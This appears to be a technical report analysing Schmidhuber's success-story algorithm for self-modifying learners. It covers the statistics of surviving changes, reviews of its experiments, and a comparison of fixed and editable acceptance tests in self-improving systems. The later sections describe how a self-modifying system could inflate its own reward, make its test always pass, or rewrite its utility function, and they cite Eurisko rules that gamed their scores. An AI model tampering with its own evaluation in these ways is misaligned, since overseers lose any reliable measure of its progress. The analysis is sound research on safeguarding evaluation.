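Take three periods between tests that bring rewards of 1, 2 and 6 in some order. If the order is random, each of these six lives is equally likely:

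| Rewards in order | Tests whose checkpoints remain | Number of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 1, 6, 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 6 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 2, 6, 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 6, 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The average is 11/6, or 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. After n tests, the expected number of checkpoints is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

This is about 7.5 for 1,000 tests and 14.4 for a million. The newest checkpoint has no changes above it yet, so the expected number of useless groups that SSA has tested and kept is one lower, about 6.5 and 13.4.

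The formula follows from a theorem about random walks, which are running totals of random steps. The total reward at successive test calls is the walk, and the surviving checkpoints are the corners of a string pulled tight underneath it, called the convex minorant. Abramson and Pitman (2010), in *Concave Majorants of Random Walks and Related Poisson Processes*, credit the theorem to E. Sparre Andersen, who discovered it in the 1950s. They state it for a string pulled tight above the walk, but reversing the sign of every step gives the result for the string underneath. *Convex minorants of random walks and Lévy processes* (2011) states that version directly. None of these mathematical papers deals with SSA, and Schmidhuber's papers do not use the theorem. This report applies it to SSA because the surviving checkpoints match the corners of the string.

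The theorem requires that every order of the steps is equally likely and that no two different sets of steps have the same average. Independent draws from a continuous distribution meet both conditions. The number of straight pieces in the string then has the same distribution as the number of cycles in a random permutation (rearrangement) of n objects. A cycle is a group of objects that move into one another's places. *How long is the convex minorant of a one-dimensional random walk?* (2019) also traces this link to Sparre Andersen. It gives both the average and the spread, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 checkpoints after 1,000 tests and 3.6 after a million.

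Neither the average reward nor the amount of variation affects these numbers. If rewards are whole numbers, ties can occur, and the sum is then an upper limit on the expected number.

Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote that the success-story criterion cannot justify permanent changes in random environments. They are right if "justify" means giving a good reason to keep a change. But SSA will still usually keep a few changes in such an environment, and each will satisfy the criterion.

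Some of these changes can last for the rest of the learner's life because reward happened to be low before the learner made them. Suppose the average reward between tests is 10, but the first period happens to bring only 4. SSA keeps the changes made just after the first test call as long as the average since then stays above 4. With each further test, that average is likely to move closer to 10, so it becomes less and less likely to fall below 4.

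A harmful change can also survive the test because the first period was unlucky. If the change lowered the average from 10 to 9, the new average would still be well above that of the first period, even without a later improvement masking the harm. Schmidhuber observed that the oldest changes on the stack appeared extremely safe, but this pattern could come from useless changes that followed a poor start as well as from useful ones.

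Longer evaluation helps SSA reject harmful changes but does little to keep out useless ones. If SSA ran 100,000 tests in the same life instead of a million, the expected number of checkpoints would fall only from 14.4 to 12.1. For a harmful change, suppose that it lowers the average reward from 10 to 9 and that rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. The change passes about 44% of the time if SSA compares one reward before it with one after it, and about 8% of the time with 100 rewards on each side. So even if the learner did learn to wait for reliable statistics, as Schmidhuber claimed in 2011 and *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* suggests, useless changes would still accumulate slowly.

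*SGM* ("Statistical Gödel Machine", 2025), a proposal for self-improving systems, addresses luck directly. It defines a "false commitment" as adopting a candidate that is no better than the current system, even if it is no worse. It can gather evidence by scoring both versions on the same fresh cases, drawn from a fixed distribution. It also allocates a statistical level to each attempt to confirm a candidate, including failed attempts. SSA neither defines a false acceptance nor limits how often one may occur. Its learner has only one life, so it could not score two versions on the same cases.

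### What the 132 survivors of 1994 show

At the end of the array-filling run, 132 self-modification sequences were still in effect. The learner had received reward a million times. If rewards were random, a million equally spaced tests would leave about 14 checkpoints on average, and testing at each of the billion time steps would leave only about 21.

The growth of the stack is further evidence of this. The number of surviving sequences rose from 40 after 10 million steps to 132 after a billion. With random rewards, a hundredfold increase in the number of tests adds only about 4.6 checkpoints on average, regardless of the initial number of tests.

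These comparisons are rough because the 1994 run did not meet the theorem's conditions. SSA ran after most instructions, each checkpoint marked the start of a self-modification sequence, and the learner influenced the timing of both. Successive rewards were not independent either, since the work cells kept their contents and the policy changed only gradually. If reward drifts slowly upwards for any reason, nearly every test during the rise can leave a checkpoint, so drift can produce far more survivors than independent noise.

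The count of 132 therefore suggests that reward rose persistently, but not that each surviving sequence contributed to the rise. Once a few good changes have made reward climb steadily, useless changes made meanwhile can survive with them. Schmidhuber also ran a version in which IncP and DecP had no effect, and its reward did not rise significantly. This is better evidence that self-modification caused the improvement, though it doesn't show which changes were responsible. If he had also counted the sequences that SSA would have kept in that version, that number would have been a better benchmark than the theorem.

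Even if reward were random, the test would eliminate almost all changes, so a low survival rate isn't evidence that the surviving changes are good. In 1994, Schmidhuber expected useful self-modifications to be rare, and in the 1997 function-learning experiment only about 200 of some 500,000 changes remained at the end. If each of the 500,000 changes had formed its own group, with equally spaced tests, fewer than 14 would have been expected to remain by chance.

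### Success with no surviving changes

The success-story criterion is satisfied when no changes survive, because there are no reward rates to compare. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* calls this the trivial case. A learner therefore meets the criterion if it has never modified itself or if SSA has undone all its changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledged that, in the worst case, the guaranteed success story is empty. The probability floor ensures that the learner keeps trying changes, but not that any of them will survive.

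If reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, only the trivial case is possible, in which no change survives. Suppose the rewards between tests would be 10, 9, 8 and 7 without any changes. After the second test, the learner finds a change that would slow the decline, giving 8.9 in the third period and 8.8 in the fourth. At the third test, the rate since the change is 8.9 per period, below the lifetime average of 9.3, so SSA undoes the change and the next reward is 7 instead of 8.8.

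The test's result therefore does not prove whether a change helped or harmed the learner. Here the learner would have been better off with the change, but SSA compared the reward after it with higher earlier reward that was no longer available. Schmidhuber and colleagues listed such "unfriendly" environments among the method's limitations.

Negative reward does not necessarily cause this problem. If a learner receives −10, −8, −5 and −3 in successive periods, its total reward falls from −10 to −26, but its reward rate rises and every test passes.

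A success story is possible even in some zero-sum games, as Schmidhuber and colleagues reported for three agents that chased one another. The players' reward rates always add up to zero, so they can't all rise over the same period. But each player's rates are measured from its own checkpoints, so all the players can have surviving changes at the same time.

### No promise of steady progress, the best policy or speed

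SSA does not guarantee that reward will rise from one fixed interval to the next. In the worked example, the learner's reward rates over successive 100-step intervals were 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, where the last two figures are the average over the final 200 steps. After the SSA call at step 600, the surviving checkpoints divided the same 600 steps into two intervals, with rates of 0.10 and 0.16. These rates rise because SSA chose the intervals after the rewards had arrived.

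Surviving the test also doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy. SSA compares the learner's record only with its own past, so a poor policy can pass if earlier ones were worse. A much better policy may require several changes that each reduce reward until all are in place, and the learner may never make them together before a test. *Goedel Machines*, a paper on Schmidhuber's later self-improving design, says that SSA measures the usefulness of past self-modifications empirically and does not necessarily encourage provably optimal ones.

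Schmidhuber and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 1997 that, in a certain sense, the learner "cannot help getting better". They assumed that the environment and the instructions allow changes that speed up reward in the long term, and that no instruction's probability can vanish. The learner will then continue to make changes, and SSA will keep those that meet the criterion. This is a sound reason to expect improvement eventually, but some of the changes SSA keeps will have survived by luck, and the learner's life may end before it finds a good one.

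They gave no estimate of how long improvement might take, because that depends on the environment and the instructions the programmer supplies. In the array-filling run, the learner first got 21 of the 30 variables right after about 109 million steps, and took nearly 100 million more to get more than 21 right.

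## Experiments with and without the test

Two experiments run the same learner with and without the test, which is the most direct way to find out whether SSA helps. One is the 1997 maze sequence by Schmidhuber and colleagues, and the other is a small re-implementation described in cybertronai's informal web write-up, *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*. In both, the programmer supplied a fixed learning routine, so the policy did not contain its own learning instructions. None of the experiments with self-modifying policies includes a run that removes only SSA.

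| Experiment | What the runs compare |
|---|---|
| Array-filling and maze, 1994 | Self-modification and SSA together, against neither |
| Maze sequence, 1997 | One learning routine with and without SSA |
| Re-implementation in a small maze | One learning routine with and without SSA, and a fresh start for each goal |
| Function learning, 1997 | One self-modifying learner with SSA, against an estimate for random search |
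| Two agents with keys and doors | Learners with SSA, against Q-learning |
| Three agents in pursuit | Learners with SSA only |
| Mazes, 2019 | Several learners with SSA, against a neural network without it |
| Changing tasks, 2020 | The original SSA, two corrected forms of it, and a neural network without it |

### Switching off self-modification

In 1994, Schmidhuber ran each task once with IncP and DecP working and once with both disabled. In the disabled run, no probabilities changed and SSA had nothing to undo, so the comparison measures the combined effect of self-modification and the test. A third run, with IncP and DecP working but no SSA, would have separated the two effects.

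In the array-filling task, the learner without self-modification averaged 1.41 correct variables per reward, out of a possible 30. About 1.0 of this came from variable 0, which the environment kept resetting to the right value. With self-modification, the average rose to about 23.7 by the end of the run. The learner first got all 30 variables right after 286,918 rewards, but its average at that point was about 18.2 because its choices were still partly random.

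The maze was a 9-by-6 grid with seven blocked fields, and the shortest route from start to goal took 14 moves. Without self-modification, the average trip took 12,637 steps and the best took 168. With self-modification, the average had fallen to 79.7 steps by the end, and the best trip took 22.

The maze learner improved in bursts. After 2.75 million steps its best trip took 83 steps, and it set no new record for the next 5.28 million. Then it broke its record six times between steps 8.04 million and 10.51 million, lowering it to 32 steps. Schmidhuber suspected that one important change had made a series of smaller ones possible, but he did not identify it.

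Schmidhuber appears to have made only one run per condition, and he wrote that he did not intend a statistically significant evaluation. The difference between 12,637 and 79.7 steps is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences are hard to interpret. For example, after about a billion steps with corrupted inputs, the best trip took 20 steps, and it later fell to 18. With reliable inputs, the best trip after a billion steps still took 22. Either the learners made little use of their inputs, or results varied considerably from run to run.

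### Adaptive Levin search

The learning routine in the 1997 maze sequence builds on Levin search, which looks for a program that solves a given problem. Each program is a short list of instructions chosen from a set of nine. Eight make the agent walk until some condition holds, such as an opening on its left, and most then turn the agent. The ninth jumps to another instruction in the program a set number of times. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

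The search proceeds in phases numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In phase n, it tries every program it has not yet run whose probability p is at least 1/n, and it stops each one after pn/c steps, where c is a constant that Schmidhuber and colleagues set to 0.005. A program with a probability of 1/9 therefore first runs in phase 16, for up to about 355 steps. Halving a program's probability delays its first run by one phase.

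Schmidhuber and colleagues first tried this search on its own, without SSA or learning from earlier goals, in a maze with 952 free fields. It found a shortest route of 127 steps after about 97 million steps of searching. A version of Q-learning that could tell every field apart needed about 695,000 steps on average. Random search and two versions of Q-learning with limited inputs had not reached the goal after a billion steps.

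Adaptive Levin search adds the learning. When a program reaches its goal, a fixed routine strengthens each instruction in it:

- The probability P of the successful instruction becomes P + γ(1 − P).
- The probability of every alternative in the same position is multiplied by 1 − γ.

The learning rate γ is between 0 and 1. If nine instructions start out equally likely, a rate of 0.05 raises the probability of a successful instruction from 0.111 to 0.156, and a rate of 0.45 raises it to 0.511. A program of four instructions without jumps becomes about 4 times as probable at the lower rate and about 450 times as probable at the higher one.

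A high rate makes the same program easy to find again but different programs harder to find. Search time is roughly inversely proportional to a program's probability, so if one necessary instruction becomes ten times less likely, the search takes about ten times as long. SSA can help by restoring the probabilities from before an adjustment.

### The 1997 maze sequence

The main experiment used a maze of 23 by 23 fields with seven goals, numbered by their distance from the start. The first goal set contained goals 1 to 4, and each later set added the next goal. The learner spent ten epochs on each of the four sets, or 40 in total. In every epoch it had to find all the goals in the current set, nearest first. The reward for a goal was 1 divided by the length of the path.

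Schmidhuber and colleagues ran this sequence under two conditions. In one, they reset all probabilities to equal values whenever the goal set changed. In the other, the learner kept its probabilities throughout. The table gives the number of steps in thousands, and its last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Condition | All 40 epochs | First epoch of each set | Other 36 epochs |
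|---|---|---|---|
| Resets, without SSA | 1,670 | 1,600 | 70 |
| Resets, with SSA | 1,050 | 984 | 66 |
| No resets, without SSA | 1,820 | 980 | 840 |
| No resets, with SSA | 873 | 671 | 202 |

When there were resets, the learner needed 37% fewer steps with SSA than without it, and when there were none, it needed 52% fewer. With resets, almost all of the reduction came in the four epochs that introduced a new goal set. Without resets, about two-thirds of the reduction came in the other 36 epochs, when the learner was searching for goals it had already found.

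The learning rate may explain this difference. The learner with neither SSA nor resets did best at a rate of 0.05, and higher rates often led to failure. At such a low rate, a newly found program becomes probable only slowly, so later searches for the same goal remain long. With SSA, the best rate was 0.2. SSA may therefore have saved time partly by allowing a higher learning rate without frequent failure.

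Most of the improvement over plain Levin search came from adaptation. Plain Levin search took about 39.4 million steps to go through the four goal sets once. Adaptation alone reduced this to 1.6 million steps with resets and 0.98 million without. Adding SSA reduced these figures by a further factor of about 1.5.

#### New goals and old habits

SSA's effect varied across goal sets. The figures below are again in thousands of steps and cover only the first epoch of each set.

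| Goals in the set | Resets, without SSA | Resets, with SSA | No resets, without SSA | No resets, with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| 1–5 | 382 | 237 | 487 | 345 |
| 1–6 | 553 | 331 | 192 | 85 |
| 1–7 | 650 | 405 | 289 | 230 |

The largest relative gain came in the third set, which introduced goal 6. Without resets, SSA more than halved the number of steps, from 192,000 to 85,000. (The paper's text puts the largest speed-up without resets at 26%, but these figures give 126%.)

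In this set, SSA undid the learner's over-specialisation to goal 5, making the final jump needed for goal 6 more likely. Goal 5 also had a slightly more complicated solution that ended with a jump, and a learner using it would have needed a smaller change to reach goal 6. However, Levin search favours simple programs and had found one without a final jump.

SSA evidently did not undo all the harmful effects of earlier practice. In the second set, the learner with SSA needed 345,000 steps when it kept its probabilities and 237,000 when it started afresh. Schmidhuber and colleagues attributed the difference to too much practice on goals 1 to 4, which made goal 5 harder to find.

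Earlier solutions also affected how good the final ones were. By the last epoch of each set, the learner with SSA needed a total of about 6,200 steps for the four sets with resets and 9,900 without resets. The learner without SSA needed about 6,900 steps with resets and 29,700 without them. With resets, the final results for the first three sets were the same with and without SSA, so the small difference between 6,200 and 6,900 came entirely from the last set.

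The small number of surviving changes also fits the idea that SSA limited over-specialisation. The learner without SSA made about five changes per goal, assuming that each reset also cleared the count. At that rate, the 61 changes that survived SSA with resets and the 63 that survived SSA without resets correspond to only 11 to 14 goals, out of 70 and 220 goals respectively.

#### How strong the evidence is

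The learning-rate results may be the best evidence for SSA, because they don't depend on choosing the best setting for each method. With SSA, the learner solved every task within 100 million steps at all 95 learning rates that Schmidhuber and colleagues tried. Without SSA or resets, it worked well only at low rates and failed to find many of the goals over large parts of the range.

The routine's lack of a probability floor is a likely explanation. At high rates, a few adjustments could reduce a necessary instruction's probability to almost zero, and after a search that found nothing, only SSA could restore that probability. A probability floor might have prevented some of these failures without SSA, but Schmidhuber and colleagues did not test one.

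The step counts are less certain. The experimenters chose the best rate for each method separately: 0.32 without SSA and 0.45 with it when there were resets, and 0.05 without SSA and 0.2 with it when there were none. They also added random noise only to the runs with SSA, because it slightly helped those runs and harmed the others. It is reasonable to compare each method at its best, but this means the runs differ in more than the use of SSA. The paper does not give the number of runs or the variation between them, so the savings of 37% and 52% could be partly luck.

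### A small re-implementation

cybertronai tested SSA in a much smaller maze, with 21 free cells. The agent always started in the centre, and the goal moved from one corner to the next, with 200 attempts at each. An attempt ended after 60 steps if the agent had not reached the goal. Every step cost 0.04 units of reward, and reaching the goal earned 1.

The policy was a table of action probabilities, with one set for each combination of wall readings and a single bit of memory. REINFORCE, a standard learning method, adjusted the table after every five attempts, raising the probabilities of actions that had led to high reward. SSA treated each adjustment as one change. A third learner started with a new random policy for each goal.

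The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in the last fifth of each task, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Goal | With SSA | Without SSA | Fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First corner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second corner | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Third corner | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fourth corner | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

SSA helped on average, but the learner that forgot everything did best. In this maze each goal was easy to learn from scratch, and habits learned for one corner led the agent away from the next. In the 1997 sequence, however, the goals became harder and their solutions had parts in common. Starting every search from scratch there took dozens of times as many steps as learning with SSA. Whether keeping old changes is worthwhile depends heavily on how the tasks are related.

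The results for the third corner also show that a single run can be misleading. In the run that cybertronai presents first, the learner with SSA succeeded in all its late attempts at this goal, and the learner without SSA succeeded in none of its own. Over ten runs, however, the learner without SSA did slightly better.

The test, applied strictly, emptied the stack whenever the goal moved. A success in six steps earns about 0.76 units of reward, while a failed attempt lasts 60 steps and loses 2.4. Five failures in a row lose 12 units, which cancels out about 16 successes. Old changes that had worked well therefore failed the test soon after the goal moved.

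To prevent this, cybertronai allowed SSA to test a change only after it had been in force for at least 200 steps. This gives only limited protection, because five failed attempts take 300 steps. In the run presented first, SSA still undid 150 of the roughly 160 changes the learner made.

According to the write-up, the 1997 experiments achieved the same effect by running each task for millions of steps before testing. That does not fit the maze sequence, where SSA ran after every search and all 40 epochs together took about a million steps. A minimum is more likely needed because of the short tasks and the cost of each step, though cybertronai did not test these separately.

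The write-up lists its differences from the original, including the learning method, the step cost, the tiny maze and the lack of increasingly difficult tasks. It is not peer-reviewed, and it cannot establish how the 1997 learners would have behaved. But it shows that SSA can improve an ordinary learning method and still do worse than starting again.

### Self-modifying learners that always had the test

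In the 1997 function-learning experiment, the functions to be learned grew gradually harder, from x + y to the eighth power of x + y − z. At any time the environment mixed two neighbouring functions in the sequence, and it made the harder one 1% more frequent whenever reward had risen fast enough over the last two trials.

After about 940 million instruction cycles and 100 million trials, the learner could calculate the last function almost perfectly. Its final program consisted of five calculations and a jump back to the start. Multiplying the reported probabilities gives a chance of about 73% that all five calculations ran as intended on a given pass. A mistake only lengthened the trial, because it did not end until the learner produced the right answer.

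Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would need 10¹⁷ trials, and on that basis reported a speed-up of about a billion. The estimate is consistent with the length of the program. Five instructions with three arguments each require 20 choices from seven options, which gives 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, possible programs.

But the order of the tasks could account for much of this speed-up. Each function after x + y − z needs only one more multiplication, which a random policy produces about once in 2,400 attempts. A learner facing the functions in this order never has to find the whole program at once. Measuring how much the test contributed would require a run on the same tasks without SSA.

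The experiment with two agents was more demanding. The agents moved through an area of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles, and each could see at most 50 pixels ahead. Agent A had to find a key and open a door for agent B. Agent B then had to go through it, find a second key and open another door, which cleared the way to the goal. Neither agent received any reward until one of them touched the goal.

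At first, the agents reached the goal once every 300,000 cycles. Over a billion cycles and 130,000 trials, the average trial became 60 times shorter, falling to about 5,000 cycles, averaged over four simulations. Several versions of Q-learning could not solve the task, so the system as a whole could learn something difficult. But the Q-learners lacked the self-modifying policy and its instructions as well as SSA, so their failure doesn't show that the agents needed SSA.

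In the pursuit game, each of three agents was both hunter and prey. An agent gained 1 unit of reward for catching another and lost 1 for being caught. The agents' stacks tended to keep growing, and Schmidhuber and colleagues took this to mean that the agents were finding better strategies. They explained that each agent's changes made its long-term reward less and less negative.

That explanation can't apply to all three agents over their whole lives, because their totals can't all be negative in a zero-sum game. A growing stack is also poor evidence of better play, since an agent's reward rate can rise because its opponents get worse. Matches between late and early strategies would have been a better measure, but the 1997 summary of the experiment mentions none.

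### Mazes and changing tasks in later work

*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* used ten easy and ten difficult mazes, with two runs in each. The shortest paths were 4 to 8 steps long in the easy mazes and 11 to 30 in the difficult ones. All the self-modifying learners had SSA, and they differed in how they used neural networks. For comparison, the experimenters ran a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN), which had neither self-modification nor SSA. A DRQN uses a neural network with memory to estimate the future reward of each action.

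The table shows each learner's average reward rate over its life, as a share of the best possible rate, in the mazes with a fixed starting point.

| Learner | SSA | Easy mazes | Difficult mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | No | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Basic self-modifying learner | Yes | 0.313 | 0.023 |
| With a simple network of fixed size | Yes | 0.325 | 0.069 |
| With a simple network that could grow | Yes | 0.312 | 0.056 |
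| DRQN alone | No | 0.615 | 0.304 |
| Self-modifying learner using DRQN | Yes | 0.592 | 0.310 |

In the difficult mazes, the basic learner did only about twice as well as random moves. The simple networks did better, but the large gains came with DRQN. Combining DRQN with a self-modifying policy gave about the same average as DRQN alone. When the starting point varied, the combination scored 0.361 in the difficult mazes, against 0.295 for DRQN alone, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

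The combined learner got stuck less often than DRQN. The experimenters checked every 10,000 steps whether a learner had earned any reward since the last check. In the difficult mazes with varying starting points, DRQN earned no reward in 24% of these intervals and the combined learner in 3%, a statistically significant difference. With a fixed starting point, the figures were 20% and 5%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

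The paper attributes this partly to SSA's long-term evaluation, and partly to the learner's ability to ignore the network where it was unreliable and to choose how much to explore. Every self-modifying learner had SSA, so the results can't separate these causes.

In his 2020 thesis, Bossens compared different forms of the test on a series of 18 tasks. He expected the original SSA to have trouble when a new task naturally offered less reward, because the lower reward rate would make good older changes look harmful. His corrected version measures reward separately for each task and subtracts the task's usual rate before combining the results. One form of this version also divides by how much reward usually varies in that task. The program therefore has to know which task is running.

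The self-modifying policy adjusted only a DRQN's learning rate and its amount of exploration. Bossens made 18 runs with each version.

| Learner | Average reward per step | Changes on the stack at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DRQN with fixed settings | 0.016 | None |
| With the original SSA | 0.015 | 20 |
| With the corrected SSA | 0.019 | 1,405 |
| With the corrected SSA, adjusted for variation | 0.017 | 1,810 |

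The stacks behaved as Bossens had predicted. Under the original SSA, the stack tended to shrink when the learner moved to a task with scarcer reward and to grow when it moved to one with more plentiful reward, with a correlation of 0.63. The corrected versions did not show this pattern, and they kept 70 to 90 times as many changes as the original.

None of the differences in reward was statistically significant. Bossens still saw a benefit in the corrected test, because runs with its first form tended to rank higher than runs with the original, with a medium effect size. That difference was not significant either (p = 0.12), so the many extra changes that survived brought no clear gain in reward.

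## Fixed and editable tests in other self-improving systems

SSA lets the learner rewrite the way it learns but keeps the acceptance test out of its reach. Designers of other self-improving systems have drawn this boundary in different places. The argument for a fixed test has three steps:

1. The system keeps or discards its changes according to a score.
2. If a change can alter the score, or the rule that uses it, that change can secure its own survival.
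3. Survival then no longer shows progress toward the original goal.

### How a change could protect itself

SSA removes a group of changes from the policy if it fails the test, but some systems use their scores less strictly. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites its own code and is then scored on a coding test. The system keeps every new version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores badly. The score only affects how often the system builds on that version later. A change that inflated its own score would still have more descendants, even though it would not need a high score to be kept, so the argument also applies when a score only guides the search.

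A change could survive SSA's test by inflating the measured reward. Suppose the learner had an extra instruction that took one step and added 10 units to the reward total. If it really earned 0.2 units per step, it could raise its measured rate to 10 by running only that instruction. If a later change returned a tenth of the learner's time to real work, the measured rate would fall to 9.02, and SSA would undo that change, leaving the false reward in place.

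The learner would not have to understand any of this. The probability floor would make it run the instruction occasionally, and changes that made the instruction more likely would tend to pass the test.

An instruction that made the comparison always succeed would be even worse, because it would need to run only once and SSA has no procedure for repairing its own test. With the 1994 floor of 0.001, the learner would almost certainly run such an instruction within the first 40,000 steps of its billion-step life.

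Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, could change its own scores. It used rules of thumb that could create and modify other rules, and each rule had a numerical worth that affected how much the program relied on it. Lenat reported that some rules gained high worth by exploiting the scoring instead of making useful discoveries. He was there to notice and intervene, whereas SSA has to work without a supervisor. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) calls Lenat's learner "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous".

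In each of these examples, the system evaluates a change to its scoring with the score that the change produced. A system could avoid this problem by evaluating any such change with the old score.

### Letting the old criterion judge the new one

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine judges changes to its own code by proofs instead of measured reward rates. It contains a formal description of its hardware, its initial code and what is known about its environment, along with a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life. While one part of the program acts on the environment, another searches for a proof that running a particular rewriting program at a certain time has higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing the search. The machine rewrites itself only after finding such a proof.

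The rewriting program can replace all of the machine's software, including the proof searcher and the utility function. It cannot write to storage reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the reward total rises by 3 whenever two specific bits are both 1, and only external inputs can change those bits. Such a machine could rewrite the code that evaluates its changes, but it could not raise its reward total by setting those bits itself.

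At first, the instruction set protects the criterion much as it does in SSA. Six instructions can modify the current proof, and none of them can insert a false theorem. Only one instruction, called check, can start a rewrite. But a rewrite may replace these instructions too, so the criterion's long-term protection comes from the proof that each rewrite requires.

Schmidhuber considered whether the machine could adopt a bogus utility function that promised huge rewards. He answered that it could not, because it would first have to prove that the switch was useful according to its present function. The proof also has to cover the later rewrites the new code would make, so the machine cannot accept a rewrite that looks good now but leads to a bad one later.

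The machine may even delete the proof searcher that tests its changes. This would save time if the best strategy were to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible. The deletion would pass the old criterion, and nothing would test later changes.

If the formal description of the environment is wrong, a valid proof can recommend a harmful rewrite. The machine also has to ignore every improvement it can't prove is beneficial, which in practice may be almost all of them. Zhang and colleagues gave the example of a coding program that receives an extra testing tool. The tool seems useful, but it may confuse the program if the tool was optimised for a different setup, and only a trial will show whether it helps.

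### Three ways to value a change of goals

The same question arises for systems that don't use proofs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses idealised agents that can replace their own utility function at any step. It describes an agent that plays chess by submitting text commands and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Because of a bug, the agent can also submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

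Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that utility counts 10% less with each step of delay, so a constant utility of 1 is worth 10 in total. The agent expects an average utility of 0.5 per step if it keeps its goal, but only 0.1, measured by its original utility function, if it changes its goal and then plays carelessly.

| Agent | How it values the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
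|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, allowing for its changed behaviour | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may make the change by accident. The realistic agent refuses because its future self would play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. In particular, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches.

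An SSA learner that could write to its reward total would resemble the hedonistic agent, since SSA would use the altered total to decide whether to keep the change that altered it. The learner can't use the realistic agent's solution, which requires predicting how a change will affect its later behaviour, because SSA judges changes only afterwards and without a model. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows these consequences, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

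They also give a reason to doubt the kind of protection SSA uses. A highly intelligent agent may find ways to modify itself that its designers did not foresee, so they consider it more robust to build an agent that does not want to make harmful changes. This is a serious objection to relying on a list of permitted instructions in a capable system. The 1994 learner was much easier to restrict this way because it chose its instructions largely at random.

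Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so the realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, even when its beliefs about the world are wrong. In SSA, the learner cannot change the probability floor, so it cannot stop exploring. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. The chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might still alter the chess program to receive a high reward without winning. SSA's fixed test doesn't prevent such tampering either, because it uses whatever rewards the learner receives.

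### Which parts stayed fixed in practice

In the self-improving systems that researchers have built and tested most fully, the test has usually been outside the part that the system can edit. An early example is the self-referential neural network that Schmidhuber published in 1993, which can read and change all its own connection weights while it processes a training sequence. Special output units select the connection to read or change, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of connections. With binary addresses, 20 units could distinguish about a million connections.

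Gradient descent adjusts the weights with which the network begins each sequence, so that the changes the network then makes lead to smaller errors. Unlike SSA, it does not keep or undo those changes individually. The network can replace its learning method during a sequence, but it can't change what counts as an error or how gradient descent responds to it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also separates fixed parts from editable ones. Each version is a code repository built around a frozen large language model, and it can rewrite its tools and working methods. The researchers fixed the rules for storing versions in an archive and for choosing which to develop further. The selection rule favours versions with high scores and few descendants. Over 80 rounds of changes, performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which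 covers several programming languages.

The original system also used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn the results of each evaluation into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the code for solving tasks and the code for modifying itself, and it can rewrite either.

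*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes such systems as "fully open-ended", but the description fits only how hyperagents produce changes, not how the changes are evaluated. In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not alter the evaluation procedure or the rule for selecting which version to develop. The tasks and language models were also fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept the selection rule fixed to isolate the effect of editable self-modification, and they wrote that fixed evaluation and selection improve stability and safety but limit how far the system can modify itself. They also tried making the selection rule editable and described the preliminary results as a sign that this is feasible.

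Researchers have also changed the test themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that guides its search with a human-designed measure based on clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. This approach resembles SSA's principle of crediting an early change with the later success it makes possible.

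| System | What judges a change | Can the system alter the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| SSA learner | Measured reward rates | No |
| Eurisko | Worth scores and Lenat's interventions | Yes, its rules could change the scores |
| Self-referential network | Errors, through gradient descent | No |
| Gödel machine | A proof of higher utility | Yes, after proving by the old standard that the change is useful |
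| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding tests and a selection rule | No |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | Task scores and a selection rule | No |

### When the fixed test measures the wrong thing

The last step of the argument for a fixed test assumes that survival measured the original goal. But a fixed test preserves the original score, which may be a poor measure of what the designer wanted. Bossens, for example, could adjust SSA's test to account for tasks that naturally offer less reward, but no SSA learner could have made that change.

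The hyperagent experiments contain another crude rule. When the researchers trained agents on paper review and robotics together, each agent first took a short check in both. An agent that failed either check skipped the full evaluation in both and received zero for all the remaining tasks. An agent with an excellent approach to robotics could therefore score badly if it produced no correct paper reviews in the check. The rule saved computing time, but a hyperagent could not change it, even if the rule misdirected the search.

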